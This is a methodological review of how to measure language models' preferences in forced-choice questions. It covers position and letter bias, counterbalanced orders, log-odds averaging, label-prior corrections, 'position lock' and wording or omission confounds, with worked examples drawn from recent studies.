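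Other researchers blame the letters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review this dispute in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values with two options per item. They report that Zheng and colleagues removed the letters in 2024 and scored the text of each option instead. A measure of how unevenly the models performed across the four answer slots then fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Moving the letters to different positions changed little. However, removing the letters also requires the researcher to read the answer differently, which may account for some of the improvement.

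Removing letters can also make position bias worse. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines where models put the right answer when they write quiz questions. With lettered options, Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Without letters, the models shifted towards the first position. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result suggests that models may still show position bias when options are unlabelled.

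These findings do not necessarily conflict, because they come from different models, tasks and tests. The dominant bias can change between two sizes of Llama 2, so measuring s and a for each model is safer than relying on a general rule.

### Size and direction in recent models

Most measurements from 2026 were made with the letters in alphabetical order, so they give only the sum of s and a. Liu and colleagues estimated this sum for 18 LLM judges. They expressed it as D, the probability of choosing the first slot (a line together with its letter) minus the probability of choosing the second when two responses are equally good. D ranged from 0.94 for GLM-4.5-Air (b = 3.5) to −0.71 for Llama-4-Scout (b = −1.8). Fifteen judges favoured the first slot and three the second. The direction differed even within the Llama 4 family, as Llama-4-Maverick had a D of 0.15.

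Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models to rate 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale. In one version, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 meant "very positive", and the other version reversed the scale. When the most probable token was taken as the answer, the reversal changed from 8.5% of ratings (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Sampling also changes some answers by chance. At temperature 0.7, asking the same question twice changed 5% of GPT-5.4's ratings, while reversing the scale changed 10%. In six of the ten models, the effect of the reversal could be distinguished from this noise.

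Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answers to the MMLU exam questions in each of the four slots and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Without worked examples or reasoning, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced it to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to position bias.

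A small gap on exam questions is weak evidence of a small gap on preference items, because v is large when the model knows the answer. If v = 6, a bias of b = 2 lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9997 in the favoured slot to 0.98 in the other. If v = 0.5, the same bias lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.18. A model may therefore look almost unbiased on MMLU and still choose by slot when it compares two nearly equal options.

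### Items with more than two options

Some probes add a third answer, such as "no preference", which raises the number of possible orders from 2 to 6. A full permutation design shows K options in every order, so it takes K! prompts, or 120 for five options. A cyclic design shifts every option one place at a time, so each option appears in each place exactly once and only K prompts are needed. For options x, y and z, the orders are xyz, yzx and zxy. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, uses such rotations for questions with up to five options.

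The three rotations above put each option in each place equally often, but they don't balance the sequence of options, since x comes before y twice and after it only once. If a model compares each option with the one before it, averaging over the rotations will keep part of that effect, while the full set of six orders would balance it. Rotating the options under fixed letters also leaves place and letter confounded, as the two-prompt swap does. Rotating the letters separately takes K² prompts for K options, which means nine prompts for three options and the four-prompt design for two.

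*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows why each item needs a full cycle of rotations. The experiment presents questions about social bias in three rotations and records whether the model answers or abstains. Using a single rotation for all items would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between answering and abstaining when only the order changed. The researchers decided in advance to drop every item with a missing rotation, because an incomplete cycle would itself create a difference between the slots.

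### Averaging log-odds or probabilities

After collecting responses in both orders, the researcher has to combine them. Suppose v = 1 and b = 4. The log-odds of picking x are 5 when x comes first and −3 when it comes second, so the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.047. Averaging the log-odds gives exactly 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.52, or log-odds of only 0.08, which makes a clear preference look like indifference. The size of the error depends on b, as the table shows for v = 1.

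| b | Probability, x first | Probability, x second | Average probability | Log-odds of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, prove the general result that if each slot adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever option it contains, averaging log-odds over a balanced set of orders recovers the preference exactly. Averaging probabilities always identifies the preferred option correctly, because the average equals one half when the preference v is zero and rises with v, but it generally gives the wrong size for the preference. Either average therefore works for ranking two options, but a researcher who wants to know how strong a preference is, or whether it changed, should average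 log-odds.

Samanta and colleagues average probabilities and also prove that the bias cancels exactly. Their proof assumes that each slot adds a fixed amount to the probability, rather than to the log-odds. This can be reasonable when the bias is small, but it fails when the bias is large. In the example with v = 1 and b = 4, the first slot would have to add 0.473 to an unbiased probability of 0.52. Adding the same amount to an unbiased probability of 0.6 would give 1.07, which is impossible. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the same b can apply to every item.

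Neither average removes a bias that depends on the content, such as a tendency to favour the first option only when it is long. Yu and colleagues give a bound for this case. If the leftover effects, averaged over the orders, shift each option's score by no more than ε, the estimated log-odds are off by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.3, any true preference stronger than 0.6 in log-odds keeps its direction, but a weaker one might not. The bound does not give the size of ε in a real model. The check in the four-prompt design can reveal some, but not all, of these effects.

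Wei and colleagues combined the two readings by multiplying each option's two probabilities and choosing the option with the larger product. This rule raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points across the six benchmarks. It picks the same option as averaging the log-odds. However, rescaling the products to sum to one would exaggerate the preference, because multiplying probabilities adds the log-odds without halving the sum. For v = 1, the rescaled probability is 0.88 instead of 0.73.

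### How much averaging shrinks a preference

The last column of the table falls in a regular way, and Liu and colleagues derived the rule in their work on OSCAR, published in September 2026. They describe each judge by a sensitivity γ, the amount by which its log-odds rise for each unit of difference in quality. If x is that difference, the average probability over the two orders is

m(x) = ½ [σ(γx + b) + σ(γx − b)]

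where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns log-odds into a probability. When the responses are equally good, m(0) = ½. The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of m at x = 0 is γ · σ(b) · (1 − σ(b)). To express this slope in log-odds, divide it by ½ · ½, the slope of σ at a probability of one half. This gives

apparent sensitivity = 4γ · σ(b) · (1 − σ(b))

The probability of choosing the first of two equal responses is σ(b), so D = 2σ(b) − 1. It follows that σ(b) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(b) = (1 − D)/2. Substituting these values gives

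apparent sensitivity = γ(1 − D²)

If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, then D = 0.8 and 1 − D² = 0.36, so near equal quality its averaged verdicts have about 36% of its true sensitivity. For b = 4 the factor is 0.07, close to the 0.08 in the worked example. The two values differ because the formula is exact only at x = 0 and the example uses v = 1.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a data set of 990 questions. They used 594 of them to estimate each judge's bias and the scores of the models that had written the responses. They used another 198 to fit each judge's sensitivity, once with the estimated bias and once without a bias term. If the formula is right, the ratio of the two sensitivities should be 1 − D². Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the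 predicted ones. For example, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was 0.36 without the bias term and 0.67 with it.

The researchers had to leave out three of the 18 judges because one of each judge's two fitted sensitivities was zero. These three had the largest values of D, all above 0.9, so the formula remains untested where it predicts the most shrinkage. For the other 15 judges, averaging the two orders usually lowered sensitivity only slightly. The median judge's sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the value from the model with a bias term, but Llama-4-Scout's was only 54%.

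Adding a bias term for each judge also improved predictions of new verdicts. Log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happened, fell by 14% to 23% on four data sets. Part of this gain is expected because knowing that a judge favours the first slot helps predict its next answer, even if the estimates of response quality are no better. Human votes test those estimates more directly. On one data set, adding the bias term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, matching the human voters' ranking. Log loss on the human votes fell from 0.569 to 0.560, a much smaller improvement.

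The same shrinkage can distort comparisons between preference probes. Suppose fine-tuning lowers b from 4 to 1 and leaves v at 1. The average probability rises from 0.52 to 0.69, which looks like a stronger preference even though only the bias changed. Researchers who compare models, or the same model before and after training, should report both b and v.

### Estimating a label prior and removing it

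Showing every item in several versions multiplies the number of model calls. An alternative that needs fewer calls is to estimate once how much the model favours each label when content plays no part, and then subtract this prior from the log-odds for every item. For example, if the model answers "A" with probability 0.8 when both options are blank, the prior is 1.39 in log-odds. If the model then gives option A a probability of 0.9 on an item, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.81 after correction, which is a probability of 0.69.

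Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, summarise two methods of this type. Contextual calibration estimates the prior from an input without information, such as "N/A". PriDe estimates the prior by permuting the options in about 5% of the data, then applies that estimate to the rest. SCOPE repeats a prompt without content many times and counts the answers, so it does not need token probabilities to estimate the prior. It then places the right answer more often in slots the model tends to avoid. This step cannot be used for preference items because they have no right answer.

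All these methods assume the bias is the same for every item. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested contextual calibration and PriDe on rating and classification tasks, and neither reduced the bias from reversing the labels. A prior estimated from blank options may not hold when the options are two detailed outcomes, and a prior averaged over many items will overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Researchers can test the assumption by showing a sample of items in both orders and computing b for each item. If b varies widely, a single correction will not work.

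Wei and colleagues compared a correction based on GPT-3.5's overall distribution of answers with their own method, which multiplies the probabilities from two readings of each item. On the ARC science questions, the correction raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while multiplying raised it by 2.3 to 3.0. On the mathematics questions, the correction gained 8.4 to 9.7 points and multiplying gained about 3, so neither method is consistently better for accuracy. For preferences, reading each item in both orders has the advantage of letting b differ from item to item.

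A very strong prior is also hard to correct for. If the model answers "A" to every blank prompt, the sampled answers give only a lower limit on the bias, so the size of the correction depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Matching the method to the available access

When token probabilities are available, the best choice is to run all four prompts for each item and average the log-odds. If the budget allows only two queries per item, they should be the base prompt and the prompt with exchanged contents. A label prior is a fallback for data already collected in only one order, and the researcher should still test it on a sample of items shown in both orders.

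Averaging log-odds requires precise probabilities near 0 and 1, which some services do not provide. JEV, a commercial model that Denney and DiGiuseppe tested, returns a probability for every option but rounds it to two decimal places. A reported 0.99 can correspond to log-odds from 4.2 to 5.3, and a reported 1.00 has no finite log-odds.

The problem is worse with sampled answers. Suppose again that v = 1 and b = 4, with twenty answers in each order. When x comes first, the model will probably choose it all twenty times. When x comes second, the model will choose it about once on average. With these counts, adding half an answer to the count for each option gives log-odds of 3.7 and −2.6, so the estimate of v is 0.57 rather than 1. There is also a 38% chance that the model never chooses x when x comes second. If it also chose x every time when x came first, the estimate of v would be zero.

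For providers that return only text, it is better to fit all the items together. The researcher either gives each pair its own v or uses the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores, and estimates a common s and a from the whole data set. This requires a record of the line and letter of every chosen option, which Liu and colleagues warn would be lost if each winner were relabelled as option A. Items on which the model always picks the same option contribute little to the bias estimate. In one of their fits, only 2,635 of 4,201 groups of swapped comparisons were informative about the bias. The probe therefore needs some close items to measure it, even if the researcher is mainly interested in strong preferences.

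A fixed number of answers should be divided equally among the four prompts, such as five each for a total of twenty. More samples of a single prompt reduce the random error but not the bias. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing some of the repeated samples with swapped ones raised agreement with human verdicts at the same cost, from 60.9% to 62.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 55.6% to 58.7% with ChatGPT.

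## When balancing hides a model that always gives the same letter

A position-locked model, which gives the same letter in both option orders, looks balanced once the researcher pools the orders. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports this in Claude Opus 4.8. On a dilemma between fairness and aggregate benefit, Opus answered "B" all forty times, so each side received half of its answers. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, changed its letter when the options swapped places and chose the same side with probability 0.93.

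### The extremity index

Won and colleagues put 18 value dilemmas to nine models, in Korean, and collected 40 one-letter answers to each dilemma, 20 in each order. They summarised each model's answers with an extremity index:

extremity = mean over items of 2|p − 0.5|

Here p is the share of answers for a given option, pooled over both orders. The index is 1 if the model always picks the same option within each item, and 0 if p is 0.5 on every item. A low value can mean that the model has no strong values or that position lock has lowered the index.

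An item counts as locked when the most common letter is the same in both orders. GPT-5.5 had an extremity of 0.95 and no locked items. Five other models had extremities between 0.77 and 0.80 and one to four locked items each. The three models with the lowest extremities were Claude Sonnet 5 (0.48, 9 locked items), Opus 4.8 (0.34, 11 locked) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.06, all 18 locked).

Extremity and the share of locked items correlate at −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this follows largely from the definitions. A locked item has an average near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so a model with many locked items can hardly have a high extremity. Computing the index separately for locked and unlocked items is more informative. Sonnet's overall extremity was 0.48, but it was 0.87 on its nine unlocked items and 0.09 on its nine locked ones. Opus had 0.62 on its seven unlocked items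 and 0.17 on its eleven locked ones.

The most common letter stays the same after a swap whenever the bias b is larger in absolute value than the preference v. A model that answers "B" every time meets this condition, but so does one with a slight bias and an even slighter preference.

### How many locks chance would produce

An indifferent model that picks letters at random will sometimes have the same majority letter in both orders, which counts as a lock. With 20 answers per order, "A" and "B" each have the majority with probability 0.412. The rest are ties, which Won and colleagues do not count as locks. The chance of a lock is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so about 6 of the 18 items would lock by chance. DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above this number. Opus's 11 are also above it, and random answers would produce at least that many with a probability of about 0.017. For Sonnet's 9, that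 probability is about 0.12, so the researchers leave Sonnet's case undecided.

That conclusion may be too cautious, because the calculation assumes random answers on all 18 items. Sonnet's unlocked items had an average extremity of 0.87, so at most one or two of them could have been answered at random. That limits the total number of random items to ten or eleven, and only about four of those should have locked.

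A stricter definition would avoid much of this uncertainty. If an item counted as locked only when at least 15 of the 20 answers in each order were the same letter, the chance floor would fall from 0.339 to below 0.001.

DeepSeek's extremity index of 0.06 is too low for random answers. Forty random answers rarely split exactly 20 to 20, so a model that answered at random would have an extremity of about 0.125, not 0. DeepSeek answered "B" 95% of the time, and a model that did this while ignoring the options would have an expected extremity of 0.051, which is close to DeepSeek's.

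Exceeding the chance floor rules out only random answering. A model that always wrote "B" because it was indifferent between the options would exceed it too.

### The same model through another client

Won and colleagues first queried Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, and DeepSeek through a general agent client that left little room for reasoning. They then collected new answers through the providers' APIs, which let programs query a model directly. The table gives the extremity and, in brackets, the number of locked items out of 18.

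| Model | Original client | API, reasoning off | API, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | no answers | 0.63 (4) |

For the two Claude models, the whole rise in extremity came from changing the client, with reasoning off before and after the change. Turning reasoning on removed two or three more locks and did not raise extremity further, though Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers. DeepSeek's change is much larger, but we can't tell how much of it came from reasoning, because its client and reasoning setting changed together and the model returns nothing through the API when it has no room to reason.

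A client may add its own system prompt, instructions that the user does not see. To test whether this matters, the researchers added a typical agent-style system prompt to the API requests. Choice probabilities moved by 0.17 on average for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet, but Opus's choices came no closer to those it had made through the command-line client. The cause of the extra locks there is therefore still unknown.

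The effect of the client also varies between models. GPT-5.5's choice probabilities differed by only 0.008 on average between its original client and the API, but by about 0.25 with a third client. Researchers who access each provider's models through a different client could easily mistake such differences for differences in the models' values.

### Comparing models that lock

Position lock can make models appear to disagree. DeepSeek's pooled probabilities differed from those of the other eight models by 0.16 to 0.47 on average because DeepSeek's stayed near 0.5 while the others' moved away from it. DeepSeek never took the opposite side from any of them. Won and colleagues put more trust in cases where two models are on opposite sides of 0.5, each by more than 0.1. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed in this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas.

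Balancing can also hide a change within a model that always gives the same letter. If fine-tuning switches the model from always answering "A" to always answering "B", every answer changes but the pooled probability stays at 0.5. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, 2026) avoid this problem when they test how a described personality changes a model's choices. They measure the change separately for each order and label assignment, then average only the sizes of the changes, so opposite shifts cannot cancel.

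For studies that report an index such as extremity, Won and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Show every item in both orders.
2. Record whether the most common letter for each item is the same in both orders.
3. Report the share of locked items beside the extremity, never in place of it.
4. Treat a low extremity as uninterpretable until position lock has been excluded, by comparing the uncertainty interval for the share of locked items with the chance floor. The researcher should set the tolerance in advance.
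5. If many items are locked, also report the extremity of the unlocked items, and make clear that it describes only those items.

The second step depends on reading the letters correctly. In an early version of the analysis, a loose parser counted letters in Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals to answer one dilemma as choices, which made it look as if the model always gave the same letter.

### A fixed letter as a sign of indifference

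Mazeika and colleagues interpret fixed letters differently. They think a model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" may use one letter as a placeholder, much as an undecided person might always tick the first box. The pooled value of 0.5 would then be the right reading of the item. They give three pieces of evidence.

A model usually gives the same letter across its uncertain choices. In a sample of pairs where the models were uncertain, GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". We would see this pattern if the letter were a placeholder, but an ordinary bias towards one letter would also produce it.

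Their second piece of evidence comes from fitting utility models with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of language models. The researchers conclude that treating a fixed letter as a 50–50 choice captures real indifference. But averaging would improve the fit even if the letter had nothing to do with indifference, because without averaging, a locked pair appears as a firm preference for whichever option came first, which no set of utilities can predict.

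A more revealing test would compare averaging, which records the locked pairs as 0.5, with leaving those pairs out. If the model is indifferent between the options in those pairs, the 0.5s are correct and including them should improve predictions for other pairs. If the model is ignoring the options, the two options in some locked pairs will have very different utilities, and including the 0.5s should make those predictions worse.

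A better fit also doesn't show that one set of utilities adequately describes a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of items, with 50 items on each of four topics. Even with wording and order held fixed, the choices were inconsistent in ways that a single ranking with random noise could not explain.

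The third piece of evidence is the car item. GPT-4o preferred the car to 1,000 dollars and preferred 10,000 dollars to the car, but at 3,000 dollars it always answered "A". A model that ignored the options would have answered "A" at the other two amounts as well. GPT-4o may not value the car at exactly 3,000 dollars, though, because it would always answer "A" at any amount where its preference was weaker than its bias toward that letter.

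### Three explanations of a locked item

A model that always gives the same letter may be ignoring the options, using the letter to mark indifference, or showing a weak preference that a constant bias outweighs. The table shows what each explanation predicts in the car example, using invented values of 3 for b and 5 · ln(sum / 3,000) for v, which is zero at 3,000 dollars. Each cell gives the log-odds of answering "A", first with the money as option A and then with the car as option A.

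| Sum offered | Constant bias | Letter marks indifference | Options ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −2.5, 8.5 | −5.5, 5.5 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| $2,000 | 1.0, 5.0 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| $3,000 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| $4,000 | 4.4, 1.6 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| $10,000 | 9.0, −3.0 | 6.0, −6.0 | 3.0, 3.0 |

GPT-4o's answers rule out the last column for this item, but they cannot distinguish the other two, because the more probable letter is the same in every row. The log-odds can distinguish them. With a constant bias, the two readings in each row always average 3 and move in opposite directions as the sum rises. If the letter marks indifference, the readings stay flat while the model is undecided, and the pull towards "A" disappears once it has a preference.

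Under the constant-bias explanation, v is −2.0 at 2,000 dollars, so the model would choose the money only 12% of the time without the bias. A researcher who took the fixed letter as a sign of indifference would record 50% instead.

Psychologists have compared similar explanations of human choices. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* describes a model which assumes that people guess when they cannot tell two stimuli apart and the task forces a choice. Another model assumes that people always judge the difference but shift the point at which they switch answers, which corresponds to a constant bias. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted both models to 19 sets of answers that showed a clear bias. The model with the shifted switching point fitted better in 18 sets, and in all 19 when the indecision model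 had symmetric limits. The same comparison would work on language models' answers, though these results don't tell us how language models choose.

### Evidence from other forced choices

Experiments on LLM judges can test whether locks occur mainly on close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models choose which of two school texts was easier to understand, and compared their choices with teachers' ratings. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of the pairs that the teachers rated closest and for 96% of those they rated furthest apart. Brocai and Becker interpret the inconsistent answers as indecision, but a constant bias would produce the same pattern, since it can only reverse weak preferences.

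Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent of the six, picked the same text in both orders for only 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the furthest. The model is unlikely to have been indifferent in more than half of the pairs that teachers found easiest to separate. The ranking derived from its answers also correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69, so it did not ignore the texts. A large bias added to a real preference explains both results.

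Some small models seem to ignore the options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. Small models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, consistently chose the first room whatever its features. The 240 pairs covered prices from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars and many different amenities, so the models are unlikely to have been indifferent to every pair.

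Larger models in the same study had a bias, but their choices also depended on the rooms. For two identical rooms, Gemini-3.1-Pro's fitted log-odds of choosing the first were 2.4, a probability of 0.92. Raising a room's price by one standard deviation lowered the log-odds of choosing it by 13.3, far more than the bias.

All three explanations may therefore be right for different models or different items. A model's position bias can also change between tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent about the school texts, it chose the first text 97% of the time, but with student essays it chose the first only 3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash locked on all 18 of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, yet it had almost no position bias when it judged summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026). In the same test, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had locked on only one dilemma, chose the second summary in both orders 794 times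 and the first only once. The clients and prompts differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the task, but they are a good reason not to reuse an estimate of b from one probe in another.

Won and colleagues' data also bear on indifference, because the models had clear preferences on many of the locked items once the researchers changed the client. Opus's extremity through the API was 0.66. Even if its seven originally unlocked items had all reached the maximum of 1, the eleven locked ones must have averaged at least 0.44, up from 0.17. The same calculation for Sonnet gives at least 0.58, up from 0.09.

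This counts against indifference only if the model already had the preferences. Instructions added by a client might change what a model prefers, and reasoning might create a new preference. Won and colleagues do not treat any of the three settings as showing a model's true values. To avoid this problem, a test has to keep the client and reasoning setting fixed while changing the options.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

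Titration can show whether a model that always gives the same letter is ignoring the options. The researcher improves one option in small steps, presenting the pair in both orders, until the model chooses that option in each. If even a very large improvement leaves the letter unchanged, the model is probably ignoring the options. If the model switches letters, it is responding to them, and the indifference point lies between the amounts at which it switches in the two orders.

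The next step is to read the log-odds in each order at every sum, as in the table above. They need to come from token probabilities or from answers sampled at temperature 1.0, because at temperature 0 a small bias can make the model always give the same letter. Suppose v is 1 and b is 1.2. At temperature 1.0, the model picks the preferred option with probability 0.90 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. At temperature 0, it always picks the first option, so the average over the two orders is 0.5 and doesn't show the preference.

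Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. They queried Qwen3.6-27B in groups of four calls, two in each order, and counted how often the votes split two to two. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of such ties from 19% to 39%. In 905 of the 929 ties across five sets of answers at temperature 0, the model had chosen the first option in all four calls. Most of the increase came from items whose votes were already close at temperature 1. This is consistent with indifference and with a strong position bias, which also brings the pooled votes close to even.

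A pair of identical options is a useful reference point because v is zero by construction. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested several LLM judges on such pairs, and they always answered "Tie" when that was allowed. The same judges showed order effects when one of two answers contained what looked like a citation, so a bias measured on identical options may not apply to different ones. In a forced choice, the researcher can compare the log-odds for the identical pair with those for the locked item. If they match in both orders, the model either values the locked options equally or ignores them, and the researcher can use titration to find out which.

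LLM judges can also be checked against an outside standard. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates each judge's verdicts into a preference and a slot bias, then checks whether the preference follows independent quality scores. DeepSeek's and Qwen's preferences did, while slot bias dominated Nemotron's verdicts. No such scores exist for a model's values, but the researcher can estimate the utilities of two locked options from their comparisons with other options. A large gap between those utilities would be evidence that the model is not indifferent between them.

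Repeating the item with reasoning on can also help show whether the model ignored the options or was indifferent between them, provided the researcher uses the same client and counts answers from complete runs. If the model ignored the options, its choices after reasoning should agree with utilities estimated from unlocked items. If it was indifferent, there is no reason to expect agreement, even if reasoning leads it to a firm choice.

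However, more reasoning does not always reduce bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models graded answers by choosing from a list of scores, and the position bias of gpt-oss rose and fell as reasoning effort increased. Won and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 on English versions of their dilemmas. At most one of the 18 items was locked at any level, so there was almost no locking for reasoning to remove. An informative test needs a model and a setting in which many items are locked at the start.

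## Matching the wording of the options and allowing a neutral answer

Swapping the order and letters of two options doesn't change their wording, so if the text of option x is more attractive for reasons unrelated to what the researcher wants to measure, x keeps that advantage. If the advantage is w in log-odds, averaging the two orders removes the position bias b but gives v + w instead of the preference v. Only changing the text can separate the preference from the effect of the wording. A large w can also push the choice probability close to 0 or 1. With w = 5 and no position bias, a model that is indifferent between the options would still pick x with probability 0.993.

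### Repairs for unequal options

The table lists six differences that can tilt a choice, with invented examples.

| Difference | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Cut or pad until the lengths match | A: Fund the clinic. B: Fund the school, so that lessons can begin there in September. | A: Fund the clinic. B: Fund the school. |
| Detail | Give the same facts about both | A: A vaccine programme saves 200 lives. B: A road-safety programme saves lives. | A: A vaccine programme saves 200 lives. B: A road-safety programme saves 200 lives. |
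| Emotional tone | Remove loaded words | A: Rescue the terrified dogs. B: Restore the wetland. | A: Rescue the dogs. B: Restore the wetland. |
| Negation | State both options positively | A: The firm does not keep the data private. B: The firm keeps the data private. | A: The firm publishes the data. B: The firm keeps the data private. |
| Action against inaction | Add a version with the default reversed | A: Stop the sale. B: Let the sale go ahead. | The same pair, plus a version in which no sale is planned. A: Arrange the sale. B: Do nothing. |
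| Social acceptability | Match the options on desirability | A: Tell the client the truth. B: Deceive the client for a colleague's sake. | A: Tell the client about the error. B: Keep the colleague's secret. |

Comparisons by LLM judges offer some evidence on how length and detail affect choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had panels of three judges compare texts that models wrote with and without an instruction to try hard. The panels tended to choose the longer essay, grant abstract or incident report, with associations of 0.20 to 0.26 between word count and choice. In incident reports, they also favoured more specific descriptions of the damage. But the judges had to pick the better text, and extra effort may make a text both longer and better, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. A researcher can isolate it by padding one option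 with neutral words and checking whether the log-odds of choosing that option change.

Options of equal length may still differ in how persuasive they are. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, had GPT-4o write more than 2,500 moral dilemmas, each with six courses of action based on different moral values, such as care, fairness and sanctity. Their rules required all six to be equally compelling. GPT-4o also graded the dilemmas, and the researchers kept 1,079 that scored high and gave a good balance of values. Even in this set, care appeared in 1,068 dilemmas and sanctity in only 803. The models consistently chose care and fairness most often, and sanctity and loyalty rarely. Some of that pattern may reflect weaker sanctity options rather than the models' values.

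Won and colleagues wrote the two sides of each dilemma to match in length and framing. They also made sure that no law, safety rule or contract settled the choice, and that the person in the dilemma had the authority to decide. If the person lacked that authority, a model could reasonably answer that the decision belongs to someone else.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

A researcher can't reword inaction as action without changing the situation, so this repair needs a second version of the item. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 moral dilemmas this way in *OMIT the Action*. In one, a driver has hit a deer and a friend could end its suffering. In the action frame, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.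 A "no" means doing nothing in both frames, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second. A model that chooses by outcome should therefore answer "yes" in one frame and "no" in the other. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

Gemma-3-12B answered no to both framings on 55% of the dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini on 45%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18% and GPT-4o on 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did so on 6%, but it answered yes to both on 23%, so a low rate of omission bias doesn't show that a model is unaffected by the framing.

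The bias was stronger on the 218 contested dilemmas, which the researchers had selected from a pool of 657 because simulated adherents of different ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight main models gave two noes at an average rate of about 0.30 on these dilemmas and 0.12 on a random sample of the others. Like position bias, a roughly constant bias towards inaction would matter most when v is small, so the second frame is especially important for calibrated items.

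Answering "no" means doing nothing in both of these frames, so two noes could also come from a bias towards the word itself. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a systematic yes–no bias, which people lack, and a stronger omission bias than people have. If d is the bias towards doing nothing and n is the bias towards "no", the log-odds of choosing the deer's death are v − d − n in the action frame and v + d + n in the omission frame. Averaging the two gives v, but d and n can't be separated because both frames contain only their sum.

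To separate them, the researcher can add two questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", or offer both courses of action as lettered options. Lettered options avoid the words "yes" and "no", and counterbalancing the letters controls for any preference for one letter.

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes such artifacts with a similar formula:

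P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's leaning, m is its susceptibility to the frame, and a smaller s makes the choice probabilities more extreme. The log-odds are the preference, θ/s, plus or minus the bias, m/s. The paper concludes that measuring a model's values requires crossing the frames of the question.

Telling the model to consider the other frame works much less well than showing it that frame. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to imagine the situation with the default reversed before answering, the rate at which it answered no to both versions rose from 6% to 68%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered that rate from 55% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B, but the rate at which it answered yes to both rose from 1% to 23%.

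### Matching options on desirability

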